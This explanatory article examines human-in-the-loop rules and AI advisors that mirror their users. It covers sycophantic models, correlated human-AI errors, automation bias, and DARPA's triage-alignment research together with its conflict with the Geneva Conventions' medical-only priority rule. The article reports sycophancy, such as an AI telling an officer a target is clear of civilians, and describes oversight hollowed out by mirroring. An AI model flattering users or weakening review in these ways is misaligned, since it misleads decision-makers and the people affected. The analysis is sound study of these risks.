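# Human Judgment Requirements and AI Advisors That Mirror the Decision-Maker

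## What human-in-the-loop rules ask for, and what a mirroring advisor is

"Human in the loop" means that a person must make or approve a decision before it takes effect. Governments, regulators and armed forces often require this when artificial intelligence is used in serious decisions. Software may rank military targets or score benefit claims, for example, as long as a person judges the result. Most software used under this condition is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person formally decides.

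The rules differ in what they require of the person in the loop. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as requiring someone who is able to override the system, not just someone who is present. US defence policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that the phrase covers all military AI, including autonomous weapons, and leaves people responsible for what those systems do. Some arrangements require only a person "on the loop", who watches and steps in on exceptions, or "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews results in bulk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest of these controls, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping under a heavy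 caseload.

A mirroring advisor is an AI advisor whose output tends to match what its user already prefers or would decide, by design or as a side effect of training. It fits poorly with all of these rules. A rule that has a person judge the AI's answer seems to depend on two judgements, but there may be only one when the advisor gives the answer its user would have given anyway. How much that matters depends on what the person was supposed to do.

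### Why rules put a person in the decision

Lawmakers rarely specify what the human in the loop is supposed to do. In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identified nine jobs lawmakers might intend for the human, and argued that nobody can tell whether a rule has worked until someone chooses one.

The most obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent them questionnaires, charged those who did not reply, and began seizing their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. In cases where a human reviewer took part, 44% of the fraud allegations were wrong. That is still very high, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is at best a rough guide to what reviewers add. After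 a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

To catch an error in an analysis, a reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out separately, as *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) observes of general-purpose AI in policing. Reviewing a narrow tool is easier, because the reviewer only has to judge whether the output makes sense given context that the reviewer has and the tool lacks.

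Another reason to have a person in the loop is that they may know context the software lacks. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk by assuming that a blood transfusion is available if needed. This assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can correct for it. A person is also needed to notice when a pattern in the data may be statistically accurate but is one that society does not want its officials to act on.

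A named decision-maker also gives a court, an inspector or a bereaved family someone to question about the result. But that person may have to answer for a decision without having real control over it. Pilots of the US Navy's F/A-18 keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, as the flight manual instructs, because the computer does it better. Kahn uses the case to show that a human can be responsible without directly steering. Crootof and colleagues give a worse example, the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and another ship, in which ten sailors died. A new navigation system had let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for the technology faced any known consequences. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls this kind of blame "scapegoating" and argues that the failures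 are often outside the human's control.

Some of the nine roles are unaffected by a mirroring advisor. A person who is there to slow an automated process down, or simply to keep a job, does so whatever the software recommends. A mirroring advisor most threatens error-catching, and people disagree about how it affects accountability.

### Four ways an advisor comes to mirror its user

A developer can design an AI advisor to match a particular decision-maker. Testers score the person on several decision-maker attributes, which are measured tendencies in how someone decides, such as favouring members of their own unit. They then use those scores as the AI's alignment target, the set of values it has to match. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pursues this in its In the Moment programme, with triage software set to decide as a given medic would.

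Software can also learn from its user's past decisions. Fitting a model to someone's diagnoses, rulings or approvals treats each one as correct, including the mistakes. Crootof and colleagues cite the general worry that training data can "replicate the biases and blind spots of the individuals who created it". Blind spots partly average out in data from thousands of doctors but not in data from one, and that doctor is the person least likely to notice them in the output.

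The third route is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Nobody has to want it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from human writing, which tends to be affirming, and developers then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. People give higher ratings to answers that fit what they already believe, so the adjustment favours agreement. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025) sets out this mechanism in presenting work by its researcher Jonathan Kwik, with the example of an officer who receives the message that a target is clear of civilians when in fact a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. The paper itself, Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes‐Men*, treats the problem as an emerging risk in targeting and other military planning. Police forces have the same exposure, as Laperruque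 (2026) argues in *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?*

Finally, a person can write their intent into the software ahead of time, specifying their aims, their limits and the trade-offs they would accept. The software then applies that standard when the person is out of contact or too slow. It is meant to match the person, and the user knows this. But it matches the person as they were when they wrote the instructions, and a commander who set a limit on Monday may have had a different battle in mind from the one they face on Thursday.

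Whether users know that the software mirrors them seems to matter a lot. A medic who has sat through the tests, or a commander who has written the instructions, can give less weight to the software's agreement, but someone whose chatbot has drifted towards agreeing with them has had no warning that they should.

### Mirroring facts, mirroring values, and three kinds of independence

These routes differ in what they copy. An advisor mirrors facts when its beliefs about the world follow the user's, and mirrors values when it weighs competing goods as the user would. Whether a family is sheltering in a building does not depend on which officer asks. But two conscientious officers can disagree, within legal limits, about how much extra danger their own soldiers should accept to spare that family.

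In principle, a designer could build an advisor that copies a commander's values but not the commander's factual beliefs. Most people who like the idea of a mirroring advisor probably want one that reports unwelcome facts and then weighs them as the commander would. But values and factual judgments are hard to separate. Even a seemingly factual question like "Is the building clear?" requires a value judgment about how sure is sure enough. Software tuned to an officer who accepts more risk could return "clear" on weaker evidence than software tuned to a cautious one.

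"Independent" is ambiguous in a similar way, and arguments about AI advice often slide between three meanings of it.

- Independence of error: the advisor's mistakes do not tend to fall on the same cases as the human's.
- Independence of values: the advisor weighs competing goods by a standard other than the user's own preferences.
- Institutional independence: the advisor is not something that the person it advises can choose, adjust or reward.

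An advisor can have any of these without the others. A deputy who shares the commander's values and depends on the commander for promotion may still catch a mistake because the deputy read a report the commander missed. A commercial AI model that the commander cannot alter is institutionally independent of the commander, but if it takes in the same faulty intelligence report, it will err in the same cases as the commander.

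A second AI system's errors aren't guaranteed to be independent of the first's, either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared language models question by question and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

### A worked example with correlated errors

Independence of error is the only kind of independence that simple arithmetic can define precisely. Suppose a human and an advisor answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 100 wrong.

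If the errors are independent, the advisor's 10% error rate also applies to the human's 100 errors, so it is wrong on 10 of them and contradicts the human on the other 90. It also contradicts the human on 90 questions that the human got right. They therefore disagree on 180 questions (18%) and agree on 820. Of the 820 answers they agree on, 810 (98.8%) are right.

Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means the human and the advisor err independently and 1 means they err on exactly the same questions. The share of questions that both get wrong rises from 0.01 to 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.082, so the advisor repeats 82 of the human's 100 errors and contradicts 18. In general, if the human and the advisor have the same error rate *e* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the advisor contradicts a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*) of the human's errors.

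| Correlation of errors | Cases in which they disagree | Human's errors that the advisor contradicts | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 18% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 0.41 | 10.6% | 53.1% | 94.8% |
| 0.8 | 3.6% | 18% | 91.5% |
| 1 (perfect mirror) | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The row for 0.41 uses a correlation measured by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They gave 416 people and two AI models the same set of nearly 4,000 questions, of the kind that arise in checking AI output for falsehoods, deception or unsafe plans. Errors correlated at 0.41 between humans and models, and at 0.60 between the two models. Their questions were much harder than the ones in the example (humans and AI each got well over a third wrong), so the row only illustrates the effect of a correlation that size. Still, the figure suggests that even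 an AI model with no special tuning to its user makes errors that are far from independent of human errors.

The arithmetic is the same whether the person is checking the machine or the machine is checking the person. Human-in-the-loop rules are mostly meant to have the person catch the machine's errors, but at a correlation of 0.8 the person contradicts only 18% of them, even though neither has become less accurate.

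High agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because two judges who are each right 90% of the time will often agree by chance. Goel and colleagues put this chance agreement at a minimum of 81% of cases. On yes-or-no questions it is 82%, since two wrong answers are then the same answer. The standard correction divides the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. At 96.4% agreement, that is (0.964 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), which gives back the 0.8. An auditor could do this calculation for a real advisor, given a batch of cases with known answers and a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, though few organisations are likely to have such a record.

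People do not make this correction in their heads. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model the effects of correlation neglect, the mistake of treating an AI's recommendation as separate evidence when it rests on much of what the person already knew. In the example, a person who believes the advisor is independent will expect 1.2% of the answers on which the two agree to be wrong. At a correlation of 0.8, the true figure is 8.5%, about seven times as high. An advisor that perfectly mirrors the person does not change how good the answers are, but it does change how sure the person feels, and so whether they seek another drone pass or a second scan.

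Amin and colleagues express the benefit of assistance as the value of what the AI adds to the human's existing knowledge, minus a penalty for using the assistance badly. An AI that perfectly mirrors the human adds nothing, so only the penalty remains. They find that when human and AI information overlap heavily, having the AI assist the human is never the best arrangement. It is better for the human to decide alone when the AI is weak, and for the AI to decide alone when it is strong. This result comes from a mathematical model that assumes one particular human failing, which a person who knew about the overlap could avoid.

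Disagreement is only useful if someone can work out who is right, and the example doesn't show how. The human was right in half of the 180 disagreements between independent judges. Shi and colleagues found the same difficulty in practice. Human committees scored 62.5% and the AI scored 65.3%, while choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. They tested automatic rules for choosing between the two in 260 setups. Even with the best rule for each setup, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone.

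The larger omission is that every question in the example has a correct answer. Many of the decisions that rules reserve for humans have no single correct answer, such as which of two patients to treat first or how much leniency a defendant deserves. Nobody can count errors on such questions, so the correlation between errors is meaningless. An advisor that matches its user every time may be doing what its designers intended, so the table is not evidence against mirroring someone's values.

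### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Two well-known human biases increase the correlation. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and credit what supports an existing view. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, lists them separately among the biases that decision-support systems may affect, and the distinction matters in practice with mirroring advisors.

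In automation bias, a person's judgment moves towards the machine's. The defence site War on the Rocks (2026) describes the classic targeting case, in which a commander choosing among several plausible targets picks the wrong one by giving too much weight to the system's recommendation. The effect can be large. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, which attributed 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance to automation bias. Shi and colleagues found what looks like a similar effect. They showed some raters three candidate answers from a model, in random order, and gave others a task that the model had broken into parts and largely filled in. On the questions that the model got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with the candidate answers; for the filled-in tasks, it dropped from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison was observational,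 so the assistance may not account for all of the difference.

A mirroring advisor fits its output to what the person already thinks. An officer who hopes that a building is empty, and reads that it is, believes the message because it fits that hope, without deferring to the machine. Experiments have measured how agreeable advice affects the people who receive it, but even without those results it is clear that the usual remedy addresses the wrong problem. Under the AI Act, overseers should stay alert to "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". A conscientious overseer will therefore compare the output with their own judgement, but a mirroring advisor always passes that test because its output reflects the same judgement.

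The explanation attached to the advice may not help much either. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn commanders that language models make up justifications for their recommendations, and that these justifications tend to fit what the user expects rather than how the model reached its output. They add that a system's biases may grow stronger in use when they match the operator's own.

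Mirroring also makes a popular measure of oversight unreliable. This measure is the override rate, the share of cases in which the human departs from the AI's recommendation. In the worked example, a reviewer who always keeps their own first answer overrides an independent advisor in 18% of cases, an advisor correlated at 0.8 in 3.6%, and a perfect mirror in none. A reviewer who approves every recommendation also has an override rate of zero, so with a perfect mirror an inspector could not tell the two reviewers apart from the rate alone.

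### Does a mirror empty the human check?

The argument against a mirroring advisor is roughly that the rule permits the AI because a person will judge its output, and that this judgement is worth having only if it could have come out differently. Mirroring makes a different judgement much less likely, yet the file still shows a recommendation and an approval, which look to an outsider like two opinions. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), an article in an Indian military journal, calls AI the commander's "echo chamber" when it has learned to fit its outputs to the commander's perceived preferences.

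*Humanwashing* (2026) quotes the scholar Ben Green's charge that oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and to avoid answering for the harm. Green was writing about human oversight in general, but mirroring would widen the loophole, because the reviewer could study every file carefully and still find nothing to object to. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, complain that the Pentagon's decision-support tools have had little policy scrutiny because of a flawed presumption about the human judgement they leave in place.

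Critics ask whose judgement a supposedly independent advisor would bring in place of the decision-maker's. A commander or minister answers for a decision partly because they weighed the considerations themselves. An advisor with independent values weighs them by a different standard, which in commercial AI comes largely from the vendor.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is unusually open about this. *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out the values the company trains into Claude, calls the model "in many ways a direct embodiment of Anthropic's mission". Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) object in *The Code Is Not the Law* that one company drafts, implements and revises this document, with no outside body to contest what it does. They do not argue for mirroring, but their objection gives its defenders their main premise, that no accountable official has ever answered for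 the values trained into Claude.

The Pentagon has made the complaint more bluntly. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, objected on television to a company having "a different policy preference that is baked into the model", according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one that September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the possibility that over-constrained models could shut down mid-operation. A month earlier, a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation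 made under a different law, ruling that it was unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety.

Neither court had to decide whether a vendor's values belong in military advice. The restriction on domestic surveillance raises that question more directly than the one on autonomous weapons, because Anthropic objects to such surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, which is a claim of value. Its objection to autonomous weapons is mostly a factual claim that AI is not yet reliable enough to be safe in them. A large enough customer can also limit the vendor's independence. Klaassen and Schroeder report that an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

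The critics of mirroring seem to have a much stronger case on questions of fact. A false report that a house is empty does not make an officer more accountable, even if it matches what the officer already thought. On questions of value, the defenders have a real point about who should do the weighing, but their argument works best where the rule leaves the weighing to the person, and sometimes it does not. For example, testers can measure a medic's tendency to favour their own unit, and developers can reproduce it in software. But the rules of triage determine whether the medic may act on that tendency, however faithfully the software copies it.

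## DARPA's In the Moment: a triage AI set to decide as a given medic would

DARPA opened the In the Moment programme in 2022 to find out whether people will hand difficult decisions to an AI that decides the way they do. Most of its published experiments concern battlefield triage, in which a medic with several casualties must choose whom to treat first. Its engineers measure how closely the software matches a given medic and count a closer match as progress.

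DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), limits the programme to decisions on which trusted experts disagree and for which no right answer exists. Engineers normally test an AI against cases with known answers. Since these decisions have none, DARPA tests whether the AI resembles a trusted person instead. A medic can check that the software chooses much as they or a respected colleague would, even if nobody can show that it chose correctly.

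DARPA describes two possible uses. Soldiers with little medical training could use software modelled on a group of expert medics, or a combat support hospital could let software run its triage, with settings that match the senior surgeon in command. The surgeon would probably be responsible for the software's decisions, so DARPA thinks the software must match that surgeon very closely before they will let it work alone. DARPA thinks the approach of self-driving car makers, who choose one attitude to risk for every owner, would not work for armed forces because their rules of engagement and commander's intent change from one situation to the next.

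### Scoring the medic

The work starts with something like a questionnaire. Researchers put a medic through triage scenarios full of forced choices, which they call probes, and each probe is meant to bring out a particular decision-maker attribute. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four attributes:

- Merit focus: how far the medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
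- Affiliation focus: how far the medic ranks patients by how closely they are connected to the medic's own unit.
- Personal safety: how far the medic puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- Search or stay: how far the medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

People are not consistent, though, so a single number for each attribute may make a poor alignment target. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medic who wants to save as many lives as possible. That medic may start with the patients most likely to survive and move to the critical ones later, without any change of values. The team, which also works for the programme, therefore records each attribute as a spread of scores. They estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per scenario,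 but they used fewer and filled the gaps with statistical smoothing.

In a small internal test, single-number targets mostly gave match scores between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for software the team had deliberately built to match, so a low score may reflect the measurement method more than the AI.

### Choosing the patient

The simplest way to make a language model follow a target is to describe the target in its instructions. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* at Kitware, a software company under contract to the programme. For each attribute, they wrote one instruction describing a person who scores high and another describing a person who scores low. To steady the results, they ran the model five times with each instruction. Choices made under the target instruction counted as votes for an option, and choices made under the opposite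 instruction counted as votes against it. With Llama 2 13B, a small open model, accuracy when the target was a low score rose from 50.6% without instructions to 76.1% with them, and to 86.4% with voting.

*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) applied the technique to a civilian problem, choosing health insurance as a person with a given attitude to risk would.

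A later Kitware method, described in *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), no longer has the language model make the final choice. For each attribute, the model is given the scenario, the attribute's definition, five similar examples with known scores, and all the options at once. It writes out its reasoning, then scores each option between 0 and 1 for how strongly it expresses the attribute. A short calculation then picks the option whose scores across all attributes are closest to the target, measured by Euclidean distance.

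Suppose that two casualties need help. One is a stranger who got hurt while helping others, and the other is a comrade from the medic's own unit who caused the accident. With made-up scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Option | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from medic A (merit 0.8, affiliation 0.3) | Distance from medic B (merit 0.2, affiliation 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the stranger first | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
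| Treat the comrade first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

Software set to medic A treats the stranger, while software set to medic B treats the comrade. The language model's scores are the same in both cases, and only the pair of numbers in the target changes. Adams and colleagues point out that the scores, once computed, can be used for any target. One of their test sets, built from everyday moral questions, allows 117,649 targets. Mirroring every medic in a battalion would therefore take little more computation than mirroring one.

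The distance depends only on the attributes in the target, so how badly either person is hurt affects the choice only if someone adds medical need as an attribute or removes the medically worse options beforehand.

### How well the models match

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool for comparing these methods and tests four language models on the 62 triage scenarios that Hu and colleagues assembled. The tests used the instruction method, one attribute at a time, with an earlier set of six attributes that included fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", which is similar to merit focus.

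| Model | Average accuracy with no target | Average accuracy with instructions to match the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.6% | 74.1% |

The 50% in the first column follows almost automatically from the test's design. The test scores each scenario once against a high target and once against a low one. A model without a target gives the same answer both times, so it matches one target and misses the other. The aligned models got about halfway from 50% to a perfect match, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which got about a third of the way. Kaleido, which other researchers built to judge which values bear on a situation, did better, at 82.6% in its largest version.

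These are small tests. Only three scenarios cover protocol focus, the tendency to stick to the rules, so an accuracy of 83.3% on it means five right out of six. The targets were also textbook extremes, high or low, and the scenario's author assigned labels that were supposed to be obvious to a human reader. A real medic is somewhere in the middle on most things, and so is harder to match and the match is harder to score. But the language models were small even for 2025, and newer ones probably follow such instructions better. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) found that plain-language statements of priority shift the triage behaviour of capable models, though those priorities were clinical, such as how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to raise a false alarm.

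Ravichandran and colleagues illustrate the effect with a thief and a person who tried to stop him, both injured by a car. The thief's injuries are more serious. With no target, Mistral 7B treats the thief first because of those injuries. With a target of high moral desert, it treats the other person first, on the grounds that this person has more "moral merit". This counts as a success in the test because the model's choice matched the target. They acknowledge that their results have no concrete link to clinical outcomes.

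### What 64 military medical staff preferred

McVay and colleagues, who run the programme's evaluations, recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division. Most were combat medics, and the rest included nurses, paramedics and physician assistants. The main results cover 64 participants. Each participant first answered probes that measured the four attributes. The researchers then picked the available AI targets most and least like that person, and showed the participant decisions from an aligned AI, a misaligned AI and a baseline AI with no target. Participants rated how much they trusted each AI.

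Trust was higher when the match was closer. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI matched a single attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. Squaring those figures shows that alignment is associated with about 5% of the variation in trust. In its 2022 call, DARPA had hoped for a correlation of 0.3 in the programme's first phase and 0.5 in its second, on a related but not identical statistic.

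The delegation result looks much stronger. When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, exactly DARPA's target for the second phase. The two results are compatible, because a forced choice counts a slight preference the same as a strong one. It also leaves out medics who would delegate to neither AI. The 85% is therefore a preference for one AI over another, not the share of decisions that medics would delegate. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) comes close to treating it as that share when it describes the target as a rise in "the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI".

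Earlier studies in the programme were less encouraging. Cohn and colleagues tested 32 medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics on the priority they gave to saving the most lives and to patients' later quality of life. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The researchers then ran another test with simpler scenarios and a standard injury-severity score to help participants see the trade-offs. Alignment now predicted trust for lives saved but not for quality of life. When they rescored the same data with a new method for estimating people's attributes, alignment predicted trust for both. The new method may well be better, but changing the scoring after a disappointing result gives researchers more chances to find what they were looking for. The study by McVay and colleagues is stronger evidence, and its findings are consistent with those of a programme-funded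 pilot with 263 civilians, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025).

The attributes do seem to reflect real differences in how people triage. McVay and colleagues also ran a freer virtual-reality exercise, in which participants' questionnaire scores predicted the order in which they treated casualties and whom they chose to evacuate.

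### The British trials

In October 2025, trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire used the programme's methods. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes the design but gives no results. Researchers used desktop scenarios and then virtual-reality ones to measure participants' merit focus, affiliation focus, and the weight they gave to the quality and quantity of life that treatment might save. Participants then reviewed the decisions of a lead medic whose priorities either matched their own or clashed with them, and decided whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate. They learned that the medic was an AI only after the exercise.

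Hiding the fact that software made the decisions makes sense because some people distrust any machine, and their distrust could mask the effect of shared priorities. Cohn and colleagues also kept this from their participants. But a blinded trial measures whether medics like to delegate to someone who thinks as they do, and it is not very surprising if they do. A medic in the field would know that the decisions came from software, and would probably know that someone had set it to match them. A blinded trial cannot show whether that knowledge would lead the medic to discount the agreement, or make the software feel like their own and raise their trust further.

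### Trust is not quality

DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024), a podcast page, describes the goal as AI that "we're willing to trust" without being "foolish to do so". The American and British trials test whether people are willing to trust such AI. They don't examine whether the patients would have done better, so they don't test whether that trust would be foolish.

A medic who triages badly will presumably trust an AI that triages badly in the same way, perhaps more than they would trust a better medic. A programme that rewards trust could therefore spread poor judgement as efficiently as good judgement. DARPA's answer is that it copies people the military already trusts with such decisions. This is reasonable if the AI copies a senior trauma surgeon, but less so if every medic gets a personal copy.

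The quality of decisions can sometimes be measured. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* tested triage on cases where doctors can broadly tell an emergency from a non-emergency. GPT-5-mini identified 42% of the emergencies and referred 8% of the other cases, which is worrying if missing an emergency is the worse mistake. A trust rating would not have revealed this. Scenarios without a single right answer usually still have some wrong ones, such as leaving a treatable patient to bleed, and the trials could count how often those are chosen.

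An AI's resemblance to the medic may not be the best guide to whether the medic should delegate to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person should weigh an agent's values against its accuracy and the actions available to it. Delegating every kind of problem would require near-perfect agreement on values, but for one specific kind, it can be best to delegate to an agent whose values differ significantly if it knows more or can do more. A medic might do better with software that disagrees with them about whether to search or stay but is much better at spotting internal bleeding.

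### Cyber defence and the human off the loop

DARPA first planned a second phase on mass-casualty triage. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the phase that began in April 2025 moved into cyber security instead. The competing goods there are keeping data secret (confidentiality), keeping it unaltered (integrity) and keeping systems running (availability). If an intruder gets into a supply network, shutting the network down protects the data but leaves units waiting for ammunition, and two competent defenders could disagree about whether to do it. Kitware is testing autonomous agents on such choices in simulated networks. Its software now also predicts which attributes matter in a given situation, so that it can match several at once. DARPA's current programme page refers to aligning "super intelligence" with individuals, although the models McVay and colleagues name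 are Mistral and DeepSeek.

Kitware describes the second phase as enabling "human-off-the-loop delegation". In its 2022 call, DARPA had already asked for software that could take over difficult decisions without a person in or on the loop, and it ruled out any approach that needs one. Kitware also writes that its AI "supports human judgment rather than overriding it". Both statements can be true of the same code if it advises a person in one setting and decides without one in another, but these are very different uses.

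If the software decides alone, there is no human review for its similarity to the person to make meaningless. The person's judgement enters earlier, through their answers to the probes, and the software is allowed to act because it matches that person. Smith and colleagues argue for this when decisions must be made within seconds and waiting for a person would lead to deaths. The idea is coherent, but the commander would be answerable for a decision they never saw, based on answers to imagined cases.

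If the software only advises, the objection to mirroring applies again. McVay and colleagues list decision support for patient advocates as a possible use, and ask whether such agents could help decision-makers understand trade-offs. A medic would learn more about a trade-off from a version set to the opposite target than from a close copy, and the same software could produce that version with almost no extra work.

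### What the law of war says about who goes first

The programme starts from the premise that triage often has no right answer, but in armed conflict, international humanitarian law (IHL) limits the grounds for deciding who is treated first. Article 12 of *Geneva Convention (I)* provides: "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". It also forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, religion, political opinions and similar criteria. Article 10 of *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* is broader, allowing no distinction among patients "founded on any grounds other than medical ones".

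The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it is a party to the Convention. The entry *wounded and sick persons* in an online guide to humanitarian law also lists the no-distinction rule as customary law, which generally binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

The rule protects people a medic may have reason to dislike. Chatham House, a London policy institute, explains that to count as wounded under IHL, a person must need medical help and refrain from hostile acts. Civilians, soldiers and members of armed groups can all qualify. A wounded attacker who has stopped fighting therefore has the same claim to treatment as the people he shot.

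Merit focus fails this test almost entirely. Blame is not a medical reason, so a medic may not move a patient down the list for having caused the harm. If the injured thief and the man who tried to stop him were casualties covered by the Convention, the unaligned Mistral model's choice would have been lawful and the aligned model's unlawful. For the high setting, *ALIGN* instructs the model to favour patients with moral merit and lets it save resources on people hurt "during nefarious activities or due to personal neglect". For the low setting, which is labelled as a low regard for moral desert, the model "may" go by medical urgency instead. This setting is closest to the law, but it still makes following medical need optional.

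The scoring has the same flaw. In scenarios like the thief's, a model that always treats the most urgent patient, as Article 12 requires, would match every low target and miss every high one, for an accuracy of 50%. The benchmark therefore cannot distinguish a model that follows the law from one that fails to identify its user's preferences.

Affiliation focus is no better when one patient needs help more urgently than another. Preferring one's own unit over another in the same army may not be discrimination by nationality, but it has no medical basis either. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), guardian of the Geneva Conventions, makes the same point about nationality in its casebook.

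Matching a medic on whether to search or stay is much easier to defend. Both choices serve patients, and the law does not settle how a lone medic should divide the next ten minutes between the casualty being treated and others who may be out of sight. Parties to a conflict must search for the wounded when circumstances permit, so a setting that never searched would be a problem. Between the extremes, good medics can differ, and copying one of them seems lawful.

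Personal safety is also mostly lawful to copy, because Article 10 requires care only "to the fullest extent practicable", not regardless of the danger. But software has no safety of its own to protect, so the copied score sets how much danger someone else should accept. A young medic, for example, might be guided by the setting of a cautious surgeon or a reckless one. And a medic who will cross open ground for a friend but not for a prisoner is drawing a forbidden distinction, even if it is scored as concern for personal safety.

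The two attributes that the British trials added are harder to classify as medical or non-medical. Saving the most lives depends on patients' chances of survival, a medical matter, although it can conflict with treating the most urgent patient first. Quality of life is also partly medical, since doctors consider how well a patient will recover. Yet Cohn and colleagues themselves warn that a strong preference for quality of life could push patients with severe disabilities down the list. That would be a medical judgement if the reason were that treatment will not work, but not if the reason were that a disabled person's life is worth less.

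### When two patients need help equally

Dstl's announcement describes affiliation focus as a preference for someone from a similar military background "with all injuries being comparable". The programme's defenders could argue that Article 12 does not cover such a tie, because it protects the more urgent patient from losing their place. When injuries are comparable, no patient is more urgent, and the medic still has to start with someone.

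This is a fair argument based on the wording of Article 12 alone. Read literally, the article would forbid treating either of two patients first when medical reasons don't favor one over the other, which is absurd if there is only one medic. So it must allow some way of breaking a tie.

Article 10 of the protocol is stricter. It bans all distinctions on non-medical grounds, and choosing a comrade because he is a comrade is such a distinction even if his wounds are exactly as bad as the other patient's. A medic can instead break the tie by starting with the nearest patient, which fits the article's demand for care "with the least possible delay", or by tossing a coin, which draws no distinction between the patients. On this reading, the rule does apply to ties, and a state bound by the protocol may not build a high affiliation score into its triage software.

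Real ties are also rarer than the scenarios suggest. "Comparable" injuries are seldom identical, so someone has to decide that the difference is too small to matter. A medic who wants to help a friend may judge two wounds comparable when a stranger would see a clear difference. Software that copied both the medic's preference and the medic's judgment of what counts as a tie would repeat the mistake, and the medic reviewing its decision would not notice.

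Encoding the preference also makes it harder to excuse. A medic under fire who runs to a friend makes one choice in a few seconds, whereas a commander who approves an affiliation score of 0.9 sets a recorded policy in advance for every patient the software will rank. Article 12 places the duty of care on the party to the conflict that holds the wounded, so the state would be responsible for the result, no matter whose priorities the software had copied. The commander who approved the score might also be held responsible.

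Both articles govern the reasons for the order of treatment. They do not specify who decides that order or require an advisor, independent or otherwise. But those reasons come from outside the medic, and a person or system that does not share the medic's loyalties can most easily catch a breach.

### What the programme's defenders can reply

The easiest reply is that In the Moment is research. DARPA describes it as basic research and excluded proposals that would directly build the two example systems. To learn whether matching people's priorities affects their trust, researchers need priorities on which people differ, including some that nobody should act on. The programme also has legal and ethical advisers from the University of Maryland and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

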